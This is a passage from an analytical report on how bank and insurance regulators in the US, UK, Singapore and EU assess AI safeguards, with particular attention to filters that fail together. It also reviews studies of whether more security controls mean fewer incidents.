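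The guiding principle is "effective challenge", which the 2011 guidance defined as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and get them fixed. This depends on the validators' incentives, competence and influence. They should generally be people who neither built nor use the model and have no stake in its approval. They need the technical skill to criticise it and enough standing to make managers listen. Developers could do some of the validation work if an independent party reviewed it critically.

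Effective challenge concerns the independence of assessors, but it makes them more likely to find weaknesses that the safeguards share. A validator at Lender A who noticed that all four filters were prompts to one language model could tell the bank to replace some of them, which an ISO certifier may not do.

Some older techniques test directly for failures that coincide. A value-at-risk model estimates a loss that a bank's traders should exceed on only a small share of days, say 1%. Over 250 trading days, two or three larger losses are normal. If they come months apart, the model is probably fine, but three in one week suggest it fails under particular market conditions. The 2011 guidance told banks to check for such clusters as well as count the losses.

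The guidance also recommended benchmarking, which means comparing a model's output with that of an alternative model. Agreement between the two counts in the model's favour, but it warned banks against taking false comfort from that agreement. The warning applies equally to the AI judges that Yang tested.

### Aggregate model risk

The 2011 guidance told banks to consider model risk "in the aggregate" as well as model by model. It said aggregate risk is affected by interactions and dependencies among models, by "reliance on common assumptions, data, or methodologies", and by other factors that could harm several models at once. The last two describe common-cause failure in different terms, with the shared assumptions, data and methods as the coupling factors. The guidance also told banks to evaluate how one model's results affect other models that use them as inputs, which covers cascades.

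The financial crisis had made the danger of correlated losses obvious. Before 2008, banks' models underestimated how strongly losses would be correlated under extreme market stress, according to the American Banker column *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*.

A simple calculation shows how much the aggregate can differ from the parts. Suppose that a bank has n models, each forecasting the losses on a different loan portfolio, and that each forecast has an error with standard deviation σ. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the total error is

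σ√(n + n(n−1)ρ)

For ten models with σ = $10 million, this gives about $32 million if the errors are independent, $74 million if ρ = 0.5 and $100 million if ρ = 1. A validator who examined the models one at a time would find an error of $10 million for each in all three cases. The guidance gave banks no such formula and no limit on the result, so they had to decide how to assess aggregate risk.

### The revision of April 2026

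On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve numbers SR 26-2 and the OCC numbers Bulletin 2026-13. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is shorter and leaves more to the bank. These are the changes that matter most for safeguards:

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks it mainly concerns | $1 billion or more in assets, in the FDIC's version | Over $30 billion in assets |
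| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that turn data into estimates | Only complex ones; no simple arithmetic, fixed rules, generative AI or agentic AI |
| Independence of validators | Generally no role in building or using the model | Enough independence to stay objective |
| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Aggregate risk | Banks "should consider" it | "Sound practice involves assessing" it |
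| If a bank doesn't comply | The bank falls short of supervisory expectations | No supervisory criticism for that alone |

The passage on aggregate risk is almost unchanged in wording. It still lists dependencies among models and reliance on common assumptions, data or methodologies. The agencies also write that an effective inventory holds enough information to manage model risk at both the individual and aggregate levels.

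Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new guidance, finds that the agencies dropped their detailed discussions of value-at-risk testing, benchmarking procedures and the analysis of cases where staff override a model. It also finds that they put less emphasis on the independence of validators. Under the new guidance, the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on where the reviewers sit in the organisation. This has some merit, since a validator in a separate department who approves everything is no use, but an examiner can check a reporting line more easily than the rigour of a review.

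The more serious limitation is the guidance's scope. Suppose Lenders A and B are large American banks. Five of their six filters run on language models, which the agencies exclude as generative AI. The sixth, which belongs to Lender B, is a fixed set of rules, which the agencies exclude as too simple. The principle on aggregate risk therefore applies to none of the six. The guidance also excludes credit scoring done with the chatbot's language model, but it covers conventional statistical credit scores. A bank could follow the guidance by checking whether two credit models rely on the same data, without ever checking the same thing for its chatbot's filters.

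In a footnote, the agencies leave each bank to decide which controls are appropriate for excluded systems through its own risk management and governance.

Even for covered models, the new guidance makes it easier to overlook a shared weakness. Banks now sort models by materiality, which is based on how much depends on a model's output and what the bank uses it for. A model that the bank deems immaterial may need little more than an entry in the inventory and some monitoring. That is sensible for one minor model, but twenty built on the same faulty data could do serious damage together. A bank will notice this only if it assesses aggregate risk before it sets the minor models aside.

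A bank that skips this assessment won't face supervisory criticism for departing from the guidance. The agencies can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice, so in Lender A's case they could act on the unlawful advice itself.

### Generative AI after the revision

In April, the agencies also promised to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said they would do so "in the near future". It is unclear whether they have done so yet, but supervisors have taken other steps since.

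By June, regulators had begun asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. In September, the umbrella group for state banking agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). The same month, federal regulators proposed new guidance on the risks of relying on outside suppliers, and in November they extended the comment period (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

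The OCC went furthest, issuing a framework on 4 November for examiners who evaluate banks' use of "super intelligence", the government's new term for AI. The framework (OCC, 2026) covers uses such as credit decisions, fraud detection and customer service, so an examiner could apply it to the lenders' chatbots. It has sixteen components under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance.

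The framework ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. When failure would have more serious consequences, the OCC suggests stronger controls, closer human oversight and more independent validation. This is a better way to judge safeguards than requiring a fixed number of them.

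The OCC is more reserved about aggregate risk than the April guidance. It writes that the framework may help banks see how AI risk spreads between risk categories, but that it does not imply "any requirement to aggregate SI risk". The OCC probably means that banks needn't add up AI risk as a separate category, since it also tells examiners not to treat AI as one. This doesn't imply that banks may ignore shared weaknesses, but they could still miss them. If a bank uses one language model in lending, fraud detection and customer service, and each department reports only its own risk, nobody may notice that a single fault could affect all three.

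The framework gives some support to an examiner who wants to ask about common causes. Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), lists "interdependencies" among the factors a bank may consider when it classifies a use of AI, and "concentrations" among the subjects of internal reports. Monitoring may cover average performance as well as rare events that could cause serious harm. At Lender A, these points could lead an examiner to the shared language model. But the framework only suggests what examiners might consider. The OCC states that the framework sets no expectations for banks and that banks need not assess themselves against it.

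### A list of 230 control objectives

Banks that want more concrete guidance can use the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, released with the US Treasury in early 2026. The Treasury describes it as an adaptation of NIST's framework to the financial sector. According to the law firm Lowenstein's commentary, *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*, an industry body called the Cyber Risk Institute developed the framework with more than 100 financial institutions and others. The framework contains 230 control objectives covering areas such as governance, data, validation, monitoring, suppliers and consumer protection.

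A bank first answers a questionnaire about how far it has adopted AI. According to Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions*, the framework groups its controls by stage of adoption so that institutions can scale their risk management. The number of objectives a bank works on therefore depends on how much it uses AI.

The framework can reward the presence of controls or their effect, depending on the evidence that banks collect for each objective. Lowenstein rejects the label "governance checklist" and points out that many controls correspond to specific system behaviours, assigned owners and evidence that should withstand an audit. An assigned owner is evidence at level 1, but a test of the system's behaviour could reach level 4. Grant Thornton, an accounting firm, calls the approach "maturity-based" and says it evaluates how an organisation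 governs AI risks. On balance, the framework seems to reward presence more than effect. A total such as "225 of 230 objectives met" would combine answers about training records, contracts and chatbot tests, and the joint miss rate of Lender A's filters would hardly affect it.

The KPMG framework is linked to aggregate risk through SR 11-7, which KPMG lists as a source along with the EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and Singapore's guidelines. Banks that follow the framework may therefore keep applying ideas from the 2011 guidance to AI systems that the agencies left out of its replacement.

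### Britain, Singapore and the EU

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority has kept closer to the older American approach. Its supervisory statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, has five principles covering model identification and classification, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to mitigate model risk. It applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements, so it does not cover many smaller lenders.

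SS1/23 would cover more of the lenders' filters than the American guidance does. Its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative outputs, which could include a language model that labels a draft "allow" or "block". Banks should also consider applying the relevant parts of the statement to complex rule-based methods that materially affect business decisions, so Lender B's fixed rules might be covered too. The statement also gives a firm-wide model inventory an explicit role in finding common causes, because the inventory should help a bank identify direct and indirect dependencies between models and so understand its aggregate model risk. At Lender A, the inventory could reveal the shared language model.

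The Monetary Authority of Singapore published draft guidelines specifically for AI in November 2025, for consultation, so the final wording may differ. The draft covers all financial institutions and includes generative AI and AI agents, which the American agencies left out five months later. Institutions would keep an inventory of their AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. They would then apply controls in proportion to the rating throughout the system's life, including testing, human oversight and monitoring. The draft has a wider scope than SS1/23 but is less explicit about dependencies between models. Neither document sets a maximum miss rate, either for one safeguard or for several together.

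The EU addresses common causes of failure by regulating how financial firms rely on technology suppliers. Under its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, firms keep a register of their contracts with these suppliers. Before signing a contract that supports a critical or important function, a firm must consider whether it would make the firm depend on a supplier it can't easily replace, or on several contracts with the same or closely connected suppliers. European authorities also directly oversee suppliers they designate as critical to the sector. Their first list, from November 2025, named 19 companies, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The law mainly covers outages and cyberattacks, so, like the backup plans in the AI Act, it does little about filters that run normally but approve unlawful answers.

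### Principles or prescribed tests

The American agencies give two main reasons for preferring principles. A practice that works at one bank may not work at another with different risks, and generative AI is changing too fast for settled guidance. Orrick adds that examiners and banks had applied the 2011 text more rigidly than the agencies intended, especially at community banks. Banks had asked for a change. In October 2025, the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, called for an approach that balances "prudent controls" with the benefits of using AI in financial services (CBA, 2025).

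The agencies have a point about speed. If regulators had written a test in 2023 based on that year's methods of tricking chatbots, it would reveal little about a chatbot today, but banks would still have to pass it. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, former Federal Reserve official Patrick Harker (2026) argues that examiners can manage without new rules and already have some tools for making sure that AI systems operate safely.

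Critics reply that the agencies removed one framework without supplying another. The American Banker column accepts that SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance, was a poor fit for large language models and that applying it rigidly slowed their deployment. But it expects examiners to keep asking how a bank tests generative AI and who challenges it, without telling the bank what a good answer would be. It also warns against controls that exist only on paper, citing Enron's risk committee and WorldCom's internal auditors. It adds that SR 11-7 assigned responsibility model by model, while AI agents often work in chains, so one agent's error becomes the next one's input.

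Politicians have also sided with the critics. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which spent the year placing agentic AI outside their guidance. In October, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

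I think the agencies have a good case for not prescribing tests, but a weak one for not applying the principle on aggregate risk to generative AI. Whether several systems rely on common assumptions, data or methods is a question that applies to any technology, and a bank can answer much of it from its inventory. Language models arguably make the question more urgent, because one model can now do jobs that a bank would once have built a dozen models to do. The agencies could have applied the principle and still let each bank choose its tests.

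### What examiners can ask for

For conventional models at large American banks, the guidance describes evidence at level 4, because banks compare each model's output with real outcomes. Its passage on aggregate risk points towards level 5 but doesn't require banks to measure how often models fail together, and none of the guidance is binding. For generative AI, the federal guidance requires no particular level. An examiner using the OCC's framework could ask for a test of the whole chatbot, or could accept a list of controls and evidence that they operate. SS1/23 sets higher expectations for the banks it covers, including independent validation of each model and an inventory of dependencies, but it doesn't require a joint test of safeguards either.

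Outsiders can't easily learn what examiners check in practice, because their findings are confidential. Examiners tailor their work to the importance of each use, and a customer-service chatbot may rank well below the models that determine a bank's capital. In most cases they probably read the bank's own validation reports, so an examination will seldom go further than the bank's validators did. Confidentiality can also hide a cause of failure that several banks share. The Consumer Bankers Association asked the government to let banks share supervisory information with their suppliers where necessary. Without that permission, a supplier whose language model runs the filters at fifty banks might not hear about a weakness that examiners found at one of them.

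## How do insurance regulators judge AI safeguards?

A supplier whose language model runs the filters at fifty banks may well sell the same model to insurers. American insurers answer mainly to state regulators, who coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The NAIC drafts common rules and guidance, and each state decides whether to adopt them. Its work on AI mostly concerns how insurers govern their systems. Colorado and New York also consider outcomes, particularly whether an insurer's models disadvantage customers of one race.

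### The model bulletin

The NAIC adopted its model bulletin on insurers' use of AI in December 2023. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams* explains that the bulletin guides insurers on how to use AI within existing laws, such as those against unfair trade practices, and is not itself a model law or a regulation.

According to *Nearly Half of States Have Now Adopted NAIC Model Bulletin*, a summary by the law firm Quarles, insurers should have a formal written AI programme that covers governance, consumer notice, risk management and internal controls, supplier oversight, and responses to regulators' inquiries. Insurers should also expect regulators to ask for supporting documents.

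By 1 May 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the bulletin (NAIC, 2026). Hawaii was the only addition since March 2025. California, Colorado, New York and Texas have their own rules or guidance. Adoption doesn't show how strictly a state applies the bulletin, and Mondaq's *The Implications and Scope of the NAIC Model Bulletin* reported no significant enforcement in 2025.

Suppose Insurers A and B buy the chatbots of Lenders A and B, with their filters, and adapt them to answer questions about claims. The filters must now stop the chatbots from telling a policyholder that her policy doesn't cover a loss when it does. Insurer A's four filters still share one language model and together miss 5% of the harmful drafts, while Insurer B's two different filters together miss 1.4%. Both insurers could write a good AI programme, and A would have more filters to describe in it.

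### The evaluation tool, exhibit by exhibit

The NAIC has since developed a questionnaire that helps regulators find out what insurers do in practice. It was originally called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool and is now the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026), the working group changed the name to reduce confusion about the questionnaire's purpose, since it isn't a certification, a rating system or a new law.

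Twelve states, including California, Colorado and Florida, began piloting the NAIC's AI evaluation tool in March 2026. Some added it to examinations they had already planned, and others sent it to insurers as a separate questionnaire. Version 5.0, in the August papers of the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), has four exhibits. The group planned to consider a later version for adoption in November, so details may change.

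| Exhibit | What the insurer fills in | Results of safeguards | Dependence between safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Use of AI | The number of AI systems in 13 areas of its business, the types of model, and an inventory of models | Not requested | Not requested, but the inventory may reveal a shared model |
| B: AI programme | Either written answers about governance and testing, or a checklist with page references | A description of testing | Not requested |
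| C: High-risk models | Fifteen fields for each model, including its supplier, limitations and last test date | A description of testing, with no set metric or threshold | Not requested |
| D: Data | The source and use of up to 25 types of data | Not requested | Not requested, but the answers may reveal a shared data source |

Exhibit A counts AI systems rather than safeguards, so a high number suggests more exposure to risk. A regulator can stop after Exhibit A if the insurer uses little AI or uses it only for minor tasks. The inventory records each model's inherent risk, meaning its risk before any controls, so the two chatbots should receive the same rating even though A's chatbot lets through more than three times as many wrong answers.

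This is a reasonable way to choose what to examine, because an insurer can't keep a dangerous system off the list by claiming excellent controls. But version 5.0 also applies it to the insurer's own assessment in Exhibit B. An earlier draft, the NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Evaluation*, had a checklist question about how the insurer assesses and mitigates "residual" risks of unfair trade practices. The new question refers to "inherent" risks instead, so it still covers mitigation but no longer directs attention to the risk that remains afterwards. The supplement defines residual risk, but none of its questions uses the term.

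The two versions of Exhibit B could produce quite different evidence. An insurer can answer many of the checklist's 16 questions about its procedures by citing a document and a page number. In the written version, it has to discuss how it tests its systems and how it finds and corrects errors that affect consumers. It also has to explain whether the people who validate its own systems are independent of the developers. The exhibits mention no other kind of independence, so they don't ask whether the safeguards are independent of each other.

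Exhibit C comes closest to requiring results. The insurer describes how it validated a model before use and how it tests the model for accuracy, unfair discrimination and declining performance. Insurer A could report that it tests each filter every quarter and give the date of the last test without disclosing a miss rate. It might not have to complete Exhibit C, because insurers set their own criteria for high risk.

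Exhibit D can help examiners find common causes of failure. If an insurer's pricing model and fraud model both rely on one supplier's consumer score, an error in the score could affect both. An examiner could find this shared dependence by comparing the answers for the two models. Comparing supplier names in Exhibit C could also reveal that several models come from one company.

States can also add their own questions, such as which of an insurer's safeguards use the same model. Insurers could answer this easily, and the answer would reveal Insurer A's weakness, though not the resulting miss rate.

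### Evidence that a control works

According to the minutes of the NAIC's August meeting, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which sells ratings of insurers' financial strength, said a monitoring dashboard is weak evidence if it never leads to any changes. He said better evidence would be occasions when an insurer limited a model's use after monitoring found a problem, or when an employee overruled the model. His presentation did not change AM Best's rating criteria.

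When Imsirovic asks insurers about governance, their most consistent answer is that a human is in the loop. He hears this mostly in conversation and has seen little documentation of it. He would want to know whether the reviewer has enough information, time and authority to question the result. If an insurer relies on the same overworked reviewer to check several AI systems, those systems share a cause of failure, even if each system's file lists human oversight as a separate safeguard.

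Imsirovic also warned that a supplier can change how a system behaves without the insurer changing anything. At Insurer A, an update to the language model would alter all four filters at once, so last quarter's test results would no longer apply to any of them. At Insurer B, the fixed rules would work as before.

California may ask for more. In November 2026, its insurance department began asking insurers about their use of AI and planned a public workshop, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026).

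### Colorado and New York test for discrimination

A regulator can look at what happens to customers instead of judging each safeguard separately. A 2021 Colorado law prohibits insurers from unfairly discriminating through their use of outside consumer data, such as credit scores, or models based on it. The state's governance rule, which took effect for life insurers in November 2023, requires them to document how they test for unfair discrimination, including the methods, the results and what they did about any problems. Amendments that took effect in October 2025 extended the rule to car and health insurers.

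The governance rule sets no numerical limit, but in September 2023 Colorado also published a draft rule on testing for life insurers. Insurers usually don't know applicants' race, so they would have estimated it from names and addresses with a method called BIFSG. For each racial group r, the method combines three pieces of evidence:

P(r | surname, first name, location) ∝ P(r | surname) × P(first name | r) × P(location | r)

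The multiplication assumes that names and location are independent among people of the same race. If they are not, the estimates can be wrong, much as multiplying miss rates gives the wrong answer for filters that fail together.

Under the draft, an insurer would then have used regression to compare approval rates between groups, allowing for factors such as age and tobacco use. If a group's approval rate was at least five percentage points lower and the difference was statistically significant, the insurer would have had to test which variables contributed to it. A similar test of premiums had a threshold of 5%. The NAIC list from May 2026 includes Colorado's amended governance rule but no separate testing rule for the state, so those thresholds are best treated as a proposal.

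New York's Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, issued in July 2024, covers underwriting and pricing. Like the NAIC bulletin, it is guidance on existing law. An insurer first assesses whether its use of AI or outside data has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If it does, the insurer needs a legitimate and lawful explanation and should still look for a less discriminatory alternative.

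The letter suggests several statistics but sets no pass mark. One is the adverse impact ratio:

adverse impact ratio = approval rate of the protected group / approval rate of the comparison group

If an insurer approves 72% of Black applicants and 80% of white applicants, the ratio of the approval rates is 0.90. That would satisfy a common rule of thumb from US employment law, which treats a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. But the gap of eight percentage points would have triggered further tests under Colorado's draft if it remained after the adjustments. An insurer that chooses its own statistic and threshold can therefore affect whether its results look acceptable. New York reduces this problem somewhat by encouraging insurers to use several statistics.

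Either test would measure the combined effect of an insurer's safeguards against discrimination. If the insurer removes suspicious variables from its data, adjusts its model and has staff review refusals, the final approval rates reflect all three.

However, a good outcome doesn't prove that the safeguards are independent. Suppose two insurers' models would each wrongly refuse 1,000 applicants a year without safeguards, and both insurers prevent 980 of these refusals. The first has one check that misses 2% of them and another that catches nothing. The second has two independent checks that each miss about 14%, so about 2% get past both (0.14 × 0.14).

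Suppose a software update disables one check at each insurer, and the first loses its one effective check. All 1,000 wrongful refusals then get through at the first insurer, compared with about 140 at the second. Another outcome test would reveal this only after applicants had been wrongly refused. To find out in advance, a regulator would have to ask what happens when each check is switched off.

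A small gap between groups may also have nothing to do with safeguards, because the model may have been fair from the start. To credit the safeguards, the insurer has to compare the outcome with what would have happened without them. Neither state's test covers other harms, so a chatbot that wrongly tells policyholders of every race that they aren't covered would pass.

### EIOPA on combined measures

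In Europe, the AI Act classifies AI that assesses risk or sets prices for individuals' life and health insurance as high-risk. For most other uses of AI in insurance, such as handling claims or pricing car insurance, the *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management*, published by the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) in August 2025, explains to national supervisors how existing insurance law applies. The opinion adds no new requirements.

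EIOPA says insurers should first assess how much harm an AI system could do to customers or to the company, then choose measures in proportion to that harm. These measures cover fairness, data governance, record keeping, explainability, human oversight, and accuracy and security. EIOPA writes that no single measure is enough for responsible use, so insurers need a combination of complementary measures, and "cross-references and dependencies between them will be common".

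EIOPA is unusually direct here in acknowledging that safeguards depend on each other, but it presents this as a normal part of risk management rather than a danger. The passage seems to mean that an insurer can't plan each measure separately. For instance, staff can't oversee a system properly without records of what it did. EIOPA doesn't tell insurers here to check whether one fault could defeat several measures.

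The difference matters because the opinion also allows one measure to compensate for another. When an insurer can't fully explain the output of a system that processes images or text, and has no suitable alternative, it may rely more on data governance or human oversight. Better data governance could be a good substitute, since staff can check training data without understanding each output. Human oversight is more doubtful, because a claims handler who can't see why the system judged a car beyond repair has less information for deciding whether to overrule it. She can still form a separate view if she has her own photographs and a mechanic's report, but if she has only the system's answer, the lack of explanation weakens her oversight too.

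EIOPA also tells insurers to monitor the outcomes of AI systems regularly and, where appropriate, to audit them, including with fairness metrics. Like the tests in Colorado and New York, these checks can show how the measures together affect discrimination.

### Insurers that sell cover for AI failures

Some insurers have a financial reason to care whether other companies' safeguards work. Munich Re has sold cover for underperforming AI since 2018, and the start-up Armilla launched AI liability cover with insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025. Both assess a model's performance before insuring it. Armilla's cover can pay out if, for example, a chatbot's accuracy falls well below its initial measured level.

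An applicant for such cover needs test results, and a certificate or a list of filters is not a substitute. If the tests cover the chatbot with all its filters running, the insurer learns something close to the joint miss rate. These companies profit from selling policies and assessments, so what they say about how well they can measure AI risk deserves some caution. But an insurer that misjudges a chatbot has to pay the resulting claims, which an ordinary certifier doesn't.

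An insurer also has to consider how likely its customers are to fail at the same time. Suppose it covers 100 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. On average it pays $1 million a year. If the failures are independent, the chance of ten or more claims in a year is less than one in ten million. If all the companies use the same model and every claim comes from a fault that affects them all, the average is still $1 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $100 million.

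Good safeguards at each company don't remove this risk. If all 100 companies copied Insurer B's two filters, each would let few harmful answers through, but probably the same ones. An underwriter therefore needs to know both which models and filters an applicant uses and how well they perform. It can then limit its total cover for companies that depend on any one model.

Other insurers have preferred to avoid the risk. Since January 2026, they have been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Insurers also face risk from their own use of AI. Imsirovic told the NAIC that each insurer may see only its own dependence on a supplier, even though a single weakness could affect many insurers at once.

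### Required and checked evidence

The NAIC bulletin mainly leads insurers to produce evidence at levels 1 and 2 (a written programme with suitable controls), and regulators can ask for records that show whether the controls operate (level 3). The supplement also requires insurers to discuss their tests, which invites level 4 evidence, but they can complete the form by describing the tests without giving a miss rate. Regulators' checks then vary by state and examination.

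Colorado and New York come closer to level 5 for unfair discrimination, because the outcomes being tested reflect all the safeguards together. They reach it only if the insurer also measures what would happen without the safeguards. In both states the insurer runs the tests, and the regulator may see only the insurer's documentation. EIOPA's opinion also calls for monitoring outcomes but leaves the checking to national supervisors. Insurers that sell AI coverage check performance before they commit their own money, but only for companies that choose to buy it.

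## Do organisations with more controls have fewer incidents?

There is little direct evidence about AI compliance so far, because ISO/IEC 42001 has existed only since 2023, the AI Act's high-risk requirements don't apply yet, and bank examiners keep their findings confidential. Insurers that cover AI failures will eventually have claims records that show whether customers with more safeguards suffer fewer losses. Cybersecurity, hospital accreditation and workplace safety have longer records, which suggest that controls and certificates can help, but that the number of controls is a poor guide to which organisations are safer.

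Three claims are easy to confuse. The first is that the number of controls does not predict incidents. The second is that some controls matter much more than others, so a count mixes strong controls with weak ones. The third is that controls prevent fewer incidents than expected because they fail together. Most of the research compares outcomes with the number of controls or with whether an organisation is certified, so it provides little evidence about the second and third claims.

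### Why raw comparisons mislead

Organisations that face more danger usually adopt more controls. Suppose a large lender's chatbot drafts 1,000 unlawful answers a year and four filters stop 95% of them, leaving 50 incidents. A small lender's chatbot drafts 100 and one filter stops 90%, leaving 10. Someone who compared only the number of filters and incidents could wrongly conclude that filters cause harm.

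Organisations also buy controls in response to incidents. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) matched 102 American organisations that disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020 with 102 of similar size in the same industries that did not. In 2018, the two groups averaged 2.43 and 2.46 security products. By 2022, the attacked organisations averaged 6.51 and the others 5.11. A survey of both groups in 2022 would therefore have found that the victims had 27% more products, though they bought many of them after the attack.

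The difference in total products could be due to chance, but Hajizada and colleagues found clearer evidence that the victims had added more kinds of protection. The 2018 figures are weak evidence against judging security by the number of controls, since the organisations that were later attacked had as many products as the rest. But the sample is small, and the product database may be incomplete.

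Organisations with better monitoring find more of their incidents, which also distorts comparisons. In the earlier example, 50 unlawful answers a year reach Lender A's customers and 14 reach Lender B's. If A's staff notice a tenth of theirs and B's staff notice half, A records five incidents and B records seven.

Finally, a control on paper may cover only part of the system. Suppose a lender installs its filters on its website but forgets its phone app. If c is the share of harmful drafts that the filters see, and J is their joint miss rate on those drafts, then

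share of harmful drafts that reach customers = (1 − c) + cJ

With c = 80% and J = 1%, the result is 20.8%. Adding filters to the website cannot bring it below 20%. The gap in coverage works like a common cause of failure, even if every filter performs well where it runs.

### Security measures at 993 Israeli firms

*Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* (Gandal, Moore and colleagues, 2023) tries to separate the effect of controls from firms' reactions to attacks. It uses a compulsory government survey from 2020–21 and analyses the 993 firms that knew of an official 2017 cyber defence directive. Each firm reported which of 20 security measures it used and whether it had to handle a cyberattack in the previous 12 months. The average firm had 15 measures, and 46% reported an attack.

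Even after adjustment for firm size, industry and internet use, each additional measure was associated with a 2.3-percentage-point higher probability of an incident. Gandal and colleagues attribute this to firms adding measures after an attack or because they were attractive targets.

They then used an instrumental variable, which is something that leads firms to adopt more measures but affects incidents in no other way. Theirs was whether a firm had fully implemented the directive, which the government issued well before the incidents in the survey. After the adjustments, the firms that had done so had 1.24 more measures than the others. The published coefficients imply that they also had a 5.8-percentage-point lower probability of an incident. If the additional measures explain the whole difference, then

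effect of one measure = −5.8 / 1.24 = −4.7 percentage points

At that rate, a large firm with high revenue, online sales and cloud services would lower its probability of an incident from 81% to 58% by having 18 measures instead of 13. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from a reduction of about 10 points per measure to an increase of about 1 point. Still, it is fairly good evidence against the claim that additional controls achieve nothing.

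Their results also suggest that some measures matter more than others. They picked out six basic ones: strong passwords, prompt updates, two-factor authentication, malware detection, encryption and software the manufacturer still supports. For the same kind of large firm, adopting all six lowered the estimated probability of an incident from 80% to 42%.

But this result is the same 5.8-point difference divided by the 15.4-percentage-point gap in the share of firms that had all six measures. This attributes the whole improvement to the basic set. The data can't show whether the improvement came from the number of measures or from those particular six, and Gandal and colleagues draw no conclusions about individual measures.

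The method also assumes that firms that followed the directive had fewer incidents only because they had more measures. Gandal and colleagues interpret following it as a sign of vigilance, and a vigilant firm may also configure its measures better and train its staff. Their figures for the share of firms with an incident leave room for this:

| | Fully implemented the directive | Did not fully implement it |
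|---|---|---|
| All six basic measures | 47% | 65% |
| Not all six | 38% | 41% |

Firms in the top row had the same six measures on paper, yet their incident rates differ by 18 points. The study's explanation is that firms that hadn't implemented the directive may have added the measures after an attack. The same gap would also appear if firms that had implemented the directive used the measures better.

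The survey counted attempted attacks that security staff dealt with, as well as successful ones. A firm that is good at noticing attempts could therefore report more incidents than one that notices none.

### Symbolic adoption in American hospitals

Some organisations adopt a practice for appearances without making it part of their daily work, which researchers call symbolic adoption. In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) compare it to a house with an alarm company's sticker on the window but no alarm. A hospital might, for example, buy a security system and never train anyone to use it.

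Researchers followed more than 5,000 US hospitals from 2005 to 2013, counted how many of ten security tools each one had, and matched the counts with 938 reported data breaches. They expected hospitals with more tools to have fewer breaches but found the opposite. At the start of the period, each additional tool was associated with about 40% higher odds of a breach. To check whether breaches were leading hospitals to buy tools, they compared tools in one year with breaches in later years, and breaches in one year with tools in later years, but the results hardly changed. They suggest that a hospital with many tools may have more data worth stealing, or may attract hackers who want to boast.

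Angst and colleagues then used a statistical model to sort the hospitals into two groups, "symbolic" and "substantive" adopters, according to how their risk of a breach changed over time. Among symbolic adopters, each additional tool raised the yearly growth in the odds of a breach by about 6%. Among substantive adopters, the figure was about 2%, which could be due to chance. Symbolic adopters tended to be smaller, older, for-profit or religiously affiliated, and slower to adopt new technology.

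The study is weaker evidence than it first appears for this common idea of how a compliance list goes wrong. Nobody observed whether the hospitals used their tools. The model grouped hospitals using their breach records, so one group's worse record is partly a result of how the groups were defined. The standard errors on the 6% and 2% figures are about 3 and 1 percentage points, so the effect of an additional tool may not differ between the groups. Small hospitals may also have more breaches for other reasons, such as having fewer security staff.

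The counts have problems too. Angst and colleagues treated a breach anywhere in a hospital group as a breach at every member hospital, so one incident could appear many times. They gave antivirus software and an iris scanner equal weight, and their data didn't show whether a tool protected the whole hospital or only some departments. Symbolic adoption is a plausible explanation for the results, but partial coverage could also explain some of them.

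Gandal and colleagues summarise an earlier study by Kwon and Johnson, which found that hospitals that invested in security before any breach were less likely to have one later. This supports the Israeli finding that controls help when organisations adopt them before a breach.

Measures of how well an organisation runs its security may predict incidents better than a count of its controls. Bitsight's *The impact of cyber security management practices* (2023) reports a strong relationship between the quality of firms' practices and the probability of a reported incident. Bitsight sells security ratings, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Gandal and colleagues report that academic researchers have also predicted data breaches from network configuration faults visible from outside.

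Insurers could also rank individual controls by comparing applicants' questionnaires with later claims, which would test whether some controls matter much more than others. But an insurer or broker that also sells security services would profit more from some rankings than from others, and incidents that cost less than the policy's excess would not appear in the claims.

### Certificates and accreditation

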